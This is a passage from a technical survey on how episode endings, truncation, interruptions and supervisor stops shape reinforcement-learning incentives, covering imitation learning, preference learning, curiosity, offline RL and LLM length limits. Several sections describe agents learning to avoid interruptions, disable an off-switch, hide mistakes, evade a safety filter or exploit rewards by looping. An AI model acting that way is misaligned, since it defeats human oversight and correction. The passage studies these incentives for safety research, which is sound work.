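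The benefit disappears if the prior contains no information about the task beyond the stops. When the researchers trained a prior only to avoid stops, it succeeded nearly half the time, and further training with RIFT barely changed that.

False stops by the supervisor harm RIFT more than missed stops. When the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, because a missed stop only weakens the average penalty. When false stops were frequent enough to interrupt about 99% of good runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, close to RLIF's 59%. Truncation can't correct for false stops, because the agent never observes the states that would have followed.

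The supervisor's rule can also produce new behaviour. When the researchers made the supervisor stop some descents that the expert would have flown, the RIFT agent learned to approach more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. All the supervisors in the paper were programs, so it doesn't show how well the method works with people who change their standards during a session.

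### Putting an explicit price on interventions

Recent work on robot arms also explicitly penalizes interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each human intervention from the discounted task reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps before a person takes control, with the largest share on the last step. This allows for the delay between a mistake and the person's reaction. For example, if the last step loses 0.2 and the penalty halves with each earlier step, the two steps before it lose 0.1 and 0.05.

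The task reward in *Res-HIL* is sparse, so the penalties for many interventions in one episode could outweigh it. The method therefore penalises only the first few interventions in each episode. After those, the reward gives the robot no further reason to avoid needing help.

### Inferring what the supervisor dislikes

A designer may want the agent to learn from stops because the supervisor's preferences are hard to write down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a supervisor whose dissatisfaction builds up over time. Each action in each state has a cost that the agent can't see, and the chance of ending the episode at a given step is

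ρ = 1/(1 + exp(−(C − b)))

where C is the sum of the costs so far and b sets the supervisor's patience. With b = 6, the chance is about 0.2% when C is 0, 12% when C is 4 and 88% when C is 8. Costs can be negative, so pleasing behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

The same traffic situation can therefore carry different risks, depending on what the agent did earlier. If the agent knew the costs, adding C to its observations would solve this, much as adding a clock solves the problem of a deadline. Since it doesn't, it has to estimate them from when the supervisor does and doesn't stop it. Each step without a stop is evidence that the total cost is still fairly low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it in that state.

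The paper's practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to predict the costs and uses the lowest prediction, so that the agent isn't too cautious about actions it has rarely tried. It adds the total predicted cost to the observation and multiplies the value of future rewards by 1 − ρ, the chance that the episode continues. In the example, a total of 4 means that the agent gives future rewards 88% of their usual weight. CaT also scales future rewards by a chance of continuing, but its designer specifies the limits, whereas TermPG has to infer them.

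The researchers tested TermPG on Backseat Driver, a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, an imaginary passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins. In the other, five people watched recorded driving and marked where they would have ended the ride because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these examples then simulated the passenger. The table gives average total reward over five runs, excluding any penalties that a method added.

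| Method | Coins | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with a penalty for predicted cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The paper describes TermPG's result on the coin task as double that of the best ordinary method, but its average was about 50% higher. With the human model, TermPG's lead over a simple fixed penalty was smaller than the spread between runs. The penalty for predicted cost did best with the human model but worse than plain TermPG on the coin task. Across four small arcade games, it helped in some and hurt in others, so a designer would have to tune it for each task.

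Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and earning reward are aligned goals, since an agent that lasts longer collects more reward. This holds in their model only because no reward is negative.

Even with positive rewards, the agent benefits from anything that keeps the supervisor from stopping it, even if the supervisor would not want it. If pleasant driving lowers C, the agent can drive pleasantly for a while and then take a shortcut the passenger dislikes. A real agent might also hide its mistakes or disable the button. The model leaves these out because the supervisor observes every action and the supervisor's costs never change.

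### Learning as if nobody will press the button

Orseau and Armstrong instead want an agent that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still, without ending the episode. An interruption scheme has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, the replacement policy, and the probability θ that a triggered interruption takes effect.

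"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls a policy safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any replacement policy, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the learned policy still ends up as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Here θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when the rule calls for one. The agent can be interrupted constantly during training, but whenever it chooses its own actions, it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

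Q-learning has this property because of its learning target,

r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Suppose a supervisor forces the warehouse robot back inside just after it goes out. Q-learning still values going outside by the best action available there, carrying a box, even though the robot never got to do it. The algorithm learns from the forced step only that walking back empty-handed earns nothing, which is true.

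Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the value of the action taken next. If that action was the forced walk back, going outside looks like a poor choice. Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a two-state task with γ = 0.5. One action gives 0.9 every time, for a discounted total of 1.8. The other gives 1 but leads through a state where interruptions can happen. It is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to take the action that gives 0.9, which avoids the state where someone could interrupt it.

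A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the agent was forced to take a different one.

The result for Q-learning depends on how the code represents the stop. In this framework, an interruption changes the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. If the code stores a stop as a termination, the target is just r, without the value of a next action, and Q-learning learns to avoid stops when its future rewards are positive. If the code stores it as a truncation, the target is the same as for an interruption. Yudkowsky's (2017) short wiki entry *Interruptibility* describes the fix similarly, as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

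### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so the agent can never do permanent damage. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which requires interruptions to fail sometimes. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes an interruption fail with probability 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state. The probability is 1/10 on the hundredth visit and still 1/100 on the ten-thousandth, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop on a physical machine.

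Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could generate. In their result, the stop may fail with probability 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Both results describe the limit of endless learning and put no bound on how an agent behaves after finite training.

A safely interruptible agent also learns nothing from being interrupted. If the reward function doesn't penalise walking towards a cliff, the robot will keep heading for the edge, and the supervisor will have to stop it every time. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything from the supervisor's stops. Tennenholtz and colleagues instead assume that the stops are the only evidence of what the supervisor wants.

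Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. A robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to do so.

### Which algorithms ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safe in the same way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this case with a more general model, in which the action carried out can differ, for any reason, from the one the agent's policy chose. They prove that Q-learning ignores every such change, not just interruptions.

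By contrast, methods that adjust a policy only by the total reward it earned, such as evolution strategies, optimize it for the world with interruptions in it. They therefore favor any behavior that raises reward by preventing interruptions. The policy might stay out of the supervisor's view or choose actions that a safety filter fails to catch. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained action filter.

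Earlier experiments had suggested that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether it is on-policy, like Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the response. Sarsa ignores interruptions if its target uses an action from the agent's own policy. If the target uses the action that was carried out, Sarsa accounts for later interruptions but not one at the current step. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an agent trained with this version tries to disable the off-switch.

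When several agents learn together, interrupting one may change the joint behaviour that the group learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers this problem for agents that can each be interrupted separately.

Ignoring changes to its actions can also harm the agent. If a robot strains a motor until it can no longer lift an arm, the damage modifies its actions just as a supervisor holding the arm down would. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent trained with Q-learning won't detect and avoid this kind of self-damage. To get the robot to protect its motors, a designer has to include the damage in the state, so that the critic can learn how much a broken motor reduces future reward, while keeping the supervisor's stops out of the targets.

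## Endings when the reward is learned or comes from curiosity

When designers have only recordings of an expert or people who can tell good behaviour from bad, or only want the agent to explore, a program computes the reward. The formula often gives this reward a sign that nobody chose. A positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode, as an alive bonus does, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode, as a step penalty does.

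### A classifier as the reward

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier trains on steps from both the expert and the agent, and outputs D, the probability that a given step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it gets more reward for acting like the expert. The classifier and the agent train in turns.

Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common. The table gives their values for a step that looks unlike the expert's (D = 0.1), one that looks equally likely to be the expert's or not (0.5), and one that looks like the expert's (0.9).

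| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rank steps in the same order, but they can give opposite incentives to end the episode. Suppose a clumsy agent has D = 0.1 at every step. At γ = 0.99, going on forever is worth 10.5 under −log(1 − D), −230 under log D and −220 under the difference, while ending is worth zero under all three. The agent learns to survive under −log(1 − D) and to end the episode as fast as it can under the other two.

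GAIL, the original method of this kind, uses −log(1 − D). The later method AIRL uses the difference log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the classifier easily tells an untrained agent from an expert, so D is low and AIRL's reward is negative on nearly every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that agents trained this way commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

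### Looping beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show the opposite problem, survival bias, in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go back from state 2 to state 1, then to state 2 again, before going to the goal.

Suppose the agent takes this longer route and the classifier is as good as it can be. The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's data and half of the agent's, so D = 0.5 and −log(1 − D) is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's data but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the expert's data and earns 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the ratio is the same.) At γ = 0.99, the two routes return

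expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop has a higher return than the expert's route because it collects the reward for the first step twice. The expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

The classifier keeps training, but its rewards change too slowly to correct this. As the agent loops more, the step to the goal becomes rarer in the classifier's data, and the reward for that step rises. If the agent makes k loops per episode, an ideal classifier gives a reward of log(k + 2) for reaching the goal. Finishing beats another loop only when that reward exceeds about 34.5, which would take around 10¹⁵ loops per episode.

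### A classifier that knows nothing

Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much of GAIL's success comes from the sign of the reward alone. They replaced the classifier with one that outputs 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant reward of 0.69 and no information about the expert. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it scored about 1000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state.

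A constant positive reward acts as an alive bonus in Hopper because the episode ends when the robot falls. Hopper's own reward also includes an alive bonus of 1 per step, so a robot that only stays upright for 1000 steps scores about 1000. An imitation method that reaches a third of expert performance may therefore have learned nothing from the expert.

The same reward, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. An agent trained with this reward on 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality didn't recover the expert's behaviour at all.

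### Learning what the ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the classifier score the absorbing state too. They add a number to every state's description that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. Every expert or agent episode that reaches a true ending gets a step into the absorbing state and a step from there to itself. The classifier scores these steps like any others, so the absorbing state gets an explicit reward, learned from the demonstrations instead of set by hand. Adding the discounted total of this reward directly to the episode's last reward was much less stable in practice, so they store the absorbing steps and let the critic learn their value.

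If the classifier assigns D = 0.5 to the absorbing state in the three-state task and the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route returns 69.7 and the loop returns 69.0. The loop returns less because it delays the reward of 0.69 per step that starts at the goal.

For a walking robot, the learned reward has the opposite effect. An expert that never falls never enters the absorbing state, so D is close to zero there. If D is 0.01, the difference reward is −4.6 per step, or −460 in total, and falling is no longer a way to avoid the −220. This depends on how the demonstrations label endings. If the code marks the expert's 1000-step cut-off as a true ending, the classifier learns that experts end up in the absorbing state and starts to score falling as expert behaviour.

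With the learned reward, Kostrikov and colleagues' agent quickly learned the Kuka tasks from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations.

### Endings of more than one kind

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that a single absorbing state can't distinguish success from failure. They propose dropping it and using the difference reward, which they call neutral.

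Their argument uses a perfect classifier that gives R for every expert action. If other actions earn 0, an agent that keeps alternating expert and non-expert actions just before the goal gets a higher return than the expert whenever γ is above 0.618. If other actions earn −R, each detour cancels what the agent gained, so looping never gives a higher return. Ending early doesn't either, because the agent gets −R instead of a final R.

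This holds for an agent that can already follow the expert most of the way. An untrained agent earns −R on almost every step, so it does best by ending the episode, as Kostrikov and colleagues observed.

Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid tasks, with 1000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only opening the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the agent opened the red one first, and DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

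| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with the positive reward ran until the time limit. Agents with the constant negative reward solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, since reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor they went to the nearest door, which is red one time in four.

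The learned absorbing-state reward did worst in GoToDoor, where opening any of the three wrong doors, out of four, ends the episode. The expert always finishes the task, so the classifier associates the absorbing state with the expert, but opening a wrong door leads to the same state. At D = 0.5, the reward is 0.69 per step, so the rewards after the episode ends are worth about 69, far more than the agent loses by taking one wrong step. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending would let the classifier tell them apart.

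The comparison is not entirely fair to Kostrikov and colleagues' method, because Jena and colleagues rebuilt it on PPO, while the original learns from stored experience. The neutral reward's lead over log D is also small in places, such as GoToDoor, where it is about two test episodes out of 60.

### Why later comparisons disagree

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in experiments on simulated robots. The table gives scores for GAIL with PPO and five expert demonstrations, where 1 is roughly expert performance.

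| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| e to the power D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The episode endings explain most of this pattern. Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker end when the robot falls, and rewards that can go negative mostly failed on them. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to their time limit, and the reward's sign made almost no difference. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, but it would be hard to detect in these tasks because only BipedalWalker can end in success.

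Making the reward positive isn't enough, either. The reward e to the power D lies between 1 and 2.7, so an agent that looks nothing like the expert still collects 37% of the maximum for each step it stays upright. Wang suspects that this harms early learning, much as an oversized alive bonus led robots to stand still. Three other rewards, D itself, its square and its square root, have a minimum of zero and worked on all six tasks.

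Results also depend on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the difference reward did very well with two methods built on TD3 but poorly with two built on PPO.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with randomly chosen settings. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores, roughly the best score a designer could expect from trying 13 random configurations. In five of the tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and a robot hand turning a pen, the episode ends when the robot falls or drops the pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour.

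On those five tasks, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other rewards when the code had no absorbing state. This advantage disappeared when the absorbing state had a learned reward. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the positive reward had succeeded largely because of its bias, and they call the absorbing state crucial when episode lengths vary.

After this correction, the best formula depended on the source of the demonstrations. The difference reward did best on demonstrations from a trained agent, with log D only slightly behind, while −log(1 − D) did best on human demonstrations. None of the ten tasks contrasts a good ending with a bad one the way GoToDoor does, so the study doesn't answer Jena and colleagues' objection. Bugs or defaults in an implementation can also determine whether it favours long or short episodes. *DERAIL* found that two implementations of GAIL favoured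 long episodes and a third favoured short ones.

### Endings leak the task into human feedback

A reward can also be learned from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict rewards whose sum over each clip explained the choices, then trained the agent on the predicted rewards.

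When people compare clips of equal length, their choices can't determine the constant in the learned reward, because adding 1 to every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the predicted rewards to average zero. If episodes could end early, this would give the agent an incentive to end them from any state where it expects below-average rewards, whatever people thought of the ending.

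They removed early endings to avoid this, and also because a hand-written rule that ends an episode at a fall contains information about the task, even if the agent never sees the task's reward. An agent with a positive predicted reward would learn to stay upright without the human judgements, and its success would wrongly appear to come from them.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell with a penalty for leaving the healthy range, which the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, the code still reset the game after it ended but didn't signal to the agent that a life or a game was over, so training looked like one endless episode.

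The judges then had to convey that dying is bad. Their instructions were to count a clip as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying, but as average play if it began after the death. The penalty for dying thus had to come from the few clips that showed a death.

Fixing the episode length still introduces assumptions. The episode continues after an agent falls, so how bad the fall was depends on the learned reward for lying on the floor. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* advises researchers who force a fixed length to explain how it biases which policies count as best.

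The open-source library imitation, which implements imitation and reward-learning algorithms, by default stops with an error if someone runs GAIL, AIRL or preference learning on a task with variable episode lengths. According to its documentation, an algorithm can solve CartPole or MountainCar by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. An algorithm that happens to be biased toward the correct sign can therefore beat an unbiased one without having learned more.

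According to the documentation, the absorbing-state remedy lets every algorithm exploit the information in the ending equally well but doesn't remove that information. Behavioural cloning is exempt from the check because it trains on single steps and has no information about episode length.

Users can switch the check off. According to the documentation, this is acceptable for studying the bias itself, for software tests, and for tasks where the ending is trivial compared with the goal, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over, but users should disclose the ending in such cases.

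This advice is aimed mainly at people who compare algorithms. A designer who just wants a robot to walk can reasonably use the information in the ending, because falling is bad. Ending episodes early also keeps the training data free of robots lying on the floor. But a good result then shows that the learned reward works in combination with that ending, and the reward may fail in an environment that ends differently.

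### Curiosity makes death costly

Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it with a network's prediction error, which is high in unfamiliar places and shrinks towards zero as they become familiar. This reward is normally zero or positive, so it acts as an alive bonus that depends on novelty.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on Atari games and Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as the only reward. Many of the Atari games became too simple if the agents also received the signal that an episode had ended, because avoiding death was most of the task. So the researchers removed the signal and always bootstrapped from the next state, even when it was the start of a new game. Death then becomes an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

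Suppose a new room gives a curiosity reward of 0.5 per step, so exploring it has a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99. Dying sends the agent back to the start, where it needs 200 steps at a reward of 0.01 per step to return to the new room. The discounted return from the start is about 7.6, so dying lowers the return by about 42. If death terminated the episode, the agent would lose the full 50.

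The two choices differ more when the agent is stuck. In a dead end that it has explored thoroughly, the agent earns 0.01 per step, so staying is worth 1. If death counts as a termination, dying is worth 0, so the agent stays there forever. If curiosity continues across the ending, dying and starting over is worth 7.6, so the agent prefers to die. This preference helps exploration in a game, but it would be a dangerous incentive on a physical robot.

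Curiosity-driven agents trained without an end-of-episode signal still collected game rewards they had never trained on. Dying sends an agent back to the start of the game, the part it has seen most often, so dying usually earns little curiosity reward and the agent learns to avoid it.

Returns from a game's own score, unlike those from curiosity, should stop at a death, because otherwise an agent in a game with several lives can learn to die on purpose to collect the same points again. A designer who uses both rewards can train a separate critic for each, so that the curiosity critic bootstraps past a death and the score critic treats all value after it as zero.

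In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave their agent a bonus equal to the error of a network that tries to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. They combined this bonus flexibly with the game's reward, and the agent beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very hard to find. It did so without demonstrations and occasionally completed the first level.

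### Survival from data alone

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try actions itself. The critic has no data on what follows an unrecorded action, so most algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions that lead outside the data.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pessimism can replace the reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with wrong rewards, which were zero everywhere, random between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d data sets, two strongly pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, still learned to move well. They sometimes did better than with the true reward, and they kept the robot from falling for longer than the policies that had recorded the data.

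In these data sets, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long episodes are mostly good ones. A pessimistic algorithm avoids paths where the data runs out, so it avoids those in short episodes. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, and the link between length and quality a length bias.

Pessimism treats leaving the data like entering an absorbing state with the lowest possible reward. If rewards can't go below −1 and γ is 0.99, leaving the data is worth −100. A robot that receives −0.7 on every step because someone reversed the reward's sign still does better by staying up, which is worth −70. If falling were an ordinary termination, worth 0, the robot would do best to fall. Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data in the wrong-reward runs, so the agents never trained on a terminal value of 0.

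The effect vanishes when episode length carries no information. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes are equally long, agents trained with wrong rewards in most cases at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour. The effect was also weaker with data from many different policies, because an agent can then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. It also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely on Walker2d when trained with wrong rewards.

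Li and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by training with the three wrong rewards as well as the true one. If the worst of the wrong-reward agents scores 80 out of a possible 100, most of that score comes from the data set, and a high score is weak evidence that an algorithm uses rewards well.

Li and colleagues also tried to use the survival instinct on purpose. They took the data from a benchmark of safety tasks, deleted every step that broke a safety rule, and ran the ordinary algorithms on the rest. The agents generally kept violations low and performed about as well as the best specialised methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. The researchers call these results preliminary.

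In tasks with a goal, the way the data label an episode's ending determines whether the survival instinct draws the agent toward the goal or away from it. In the robot-arm data that Li and colleagues recorded, failed attempts timed out after 500 steps and successful ones ended with a termination signal. ATAC and PSPI treat a terminated success as if it lasted forever and a timeout as a path that runs out of data, so they generally matched or beat behavioural cloning even with wrong rewards. If the recordings had stopped at each success without a termination signal, the goal would look like the edge of the data, and a pessimistic agent would have a reason to avoid it.

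## Length and turn limits in language-model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer marker. A program then scores the answer, often by comparing it with a known solution, and earlier steps receive no reward. If the model works as an agent, the episode is a series of turns in which it runs commands or calls tools and reads the results, but the score still comes only at the end.

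Training code limits the number of tokens, and for agents the number of turns, partly because each batch takes as long as its longest answer. Some episodes therefore stop before there is an answer to score. Many training methods don't discount rewards, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 15,000. Any pressure on length then comes from how the code treats answers that reach the limit.

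### A group of eight answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from that answer's score. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step the example below leaves out.

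Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question. Three are correct and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and two hit the token limit. The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer under five ways of treating the two that hit the limit.

| Treatment of the two cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Score −1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 |
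| Score 0 in the average, but no update | +0.625 | −0.375 | none |
| Leave out of the average and the update | +0.5 | −0.5 | none |
| Score 0.5, an estimate of their chance of success | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Scoring an attempt 0 when it reaches the length limit teaches the model that it is as bad as a wrong answer, even if the attempt was about to succeed. A score of −1 teaches the model to finish in time, even with a wrong answer. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one is correct and scores 1, five are wrong and score 0, and two are cut off and score −1. The group's average is −0.125, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.125, and training makes those wrong answers more likely because they ended in time.

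Leaving cut-off answers out of the update avoids both problems but creates another. The update lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer but not of those in an unfinished one, so a model that is about to give a wrong answer can avoid the penalty by writing until the limit.

Counting the cut-off answers in the average makes the most difference when the model is doing well. If all six finished answers are correct, each has an advantage of +0.25 when the average includes the cut-off answers and 0 when it doesn't. Including them therefore rewards finishing without penalizing the text of long attempts.

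Averaging the loss over tokens rather than over answers can magnify the effect of cut-off answers. Suppose six answers finish at 4,000 tokens each and two are cut off at 20,000 tokens each. The two cut-off answers get 62.5% of the weight in the update if every token counts equally, but only 25% if every answer counts equally.

### Leaving out overlong answers or penalizing them gradually

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) tested two ways of treating truncated answers on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They scored correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1, and by default penalized truncated ones. They suspected that this penalty added noise because it punishes sound reasoning only for its length.

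They tested each version on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and averaged the score over 32 attempts at each problem. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + cut-off answers left out of the update | 36 |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to become likelier | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
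| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + questions dropped if all or none of the answers are correct | 50 |

The two length treatments account for 9 of the 20 points gained. But the researchers added the changes in a single order, so the table doesn't show what the gradual penalty would do alone. The test also has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3 points is about one problem. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces testing noise but doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

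Yu and colleagues limit answers to 20,480 tokens and apply a length penalty that rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit. They subtract it from the correctness score, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one at the limit earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns.

The penalty can discourage longer reasoning. Suppose the model has written 16,384 tokens and can either answer now or use the remaining 4,096. Using them all reduces the reward by 1, and a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one. Continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, or about one point for every 82 tokens. On some hard problems, the extra tokens may not help that much.

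*VL Norm* (2025) later compared versions of DAPO on CountDown, a number puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model, and found no benefit from either leaving out overlong answers or penalizing them gradually. Leaving them out produced the longest answers, which the researchers attribute to the missing penalty. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which in their view limited exploration and performance. The paper proposes a competing method, and its model and task were much smaller than DAPO's. But both effects on length are as expected from the reward arithmetic, and the results suggest that the best treatment depends on whether a model's long answers are mostly careful reasoning or mostly repetition.

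### Finishing or continuing the text

A designer can also score an unfinished attempt. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a method that cuts the reasoning short, adds a brief sentence telling the model to stop thinking, and then has it give a final answer that the program can score. The researchers argue that the added text barely disturbs training because it is short and the algorithm limits how far any one token can push the update. This assumes that the model could plausibly have written those words itself. The score measures how well the model can answer at the cutoff, so it can undervalue a promising attempt that needed another thousand tokens.

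*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-PPO, which adds a critic to estimate the value of continuing an unfinished answer. The model writes at most 8,000 tokens per training step. If an answer isn't finished by then, the algorithm trains on the part it has, and the model continues the answer in the next step, up to a total of 24,000 tokens.

At the end of the 8,000-token window, the advantage calculation needs the value of the next state, which hasn't been generated yet. Fan and colleagues assume that one more token barely changes the value, so they reuse the critic's last estimate. If that estimate is 0.6 and the reward is 0, the last one-step surprise is 0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Treating the end of the window as a termination would make the surprise −0.6. This is a version of partial-episode bootstrapping in which the episode later resumes.

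Even the wrong treatment would mainly affect tokens near the cut-off here. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.95, a surprise of −0.6 lowers the advantage of the token ten places earlier by about 0.36, but that of the token a hundred places earlier by less than 0.004. GRPO, however, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a false penalty for a cut-off affects the first token as much as the last.

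T-PPO's critic trains only on finished answers and their actual scores, so its errors don't feed back into its own targets. The 24,000-token cap is still a real ending. The scoring rule gives 1 only if the text contains the correct final answer, so an attempt that reaches the cap without that answer gets 0.

T-PPO scored 62 on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for VAPO, an earlier method with a critic, and 50 for DAPO. The researchers also report that it matched ordinary PPO with a 20,000-token limit in 60% less time. The 2-point lead over VAPO amounts to less than one problem, so T-PPO's main advantage is its speed. Despite the short window used in training, its answers were longer than those from ordinary PPO.

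*AgentMath* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that use tools. During training, it splits each run into segments, limits the tokens and tool calls in each, and puts unfinished runs back into a pool so that the model can continue them. This made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. Each run still has an overall limit, so the designer still has to decide what reward to give a run that reaches it.

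### When the penalty teaches a model to write less

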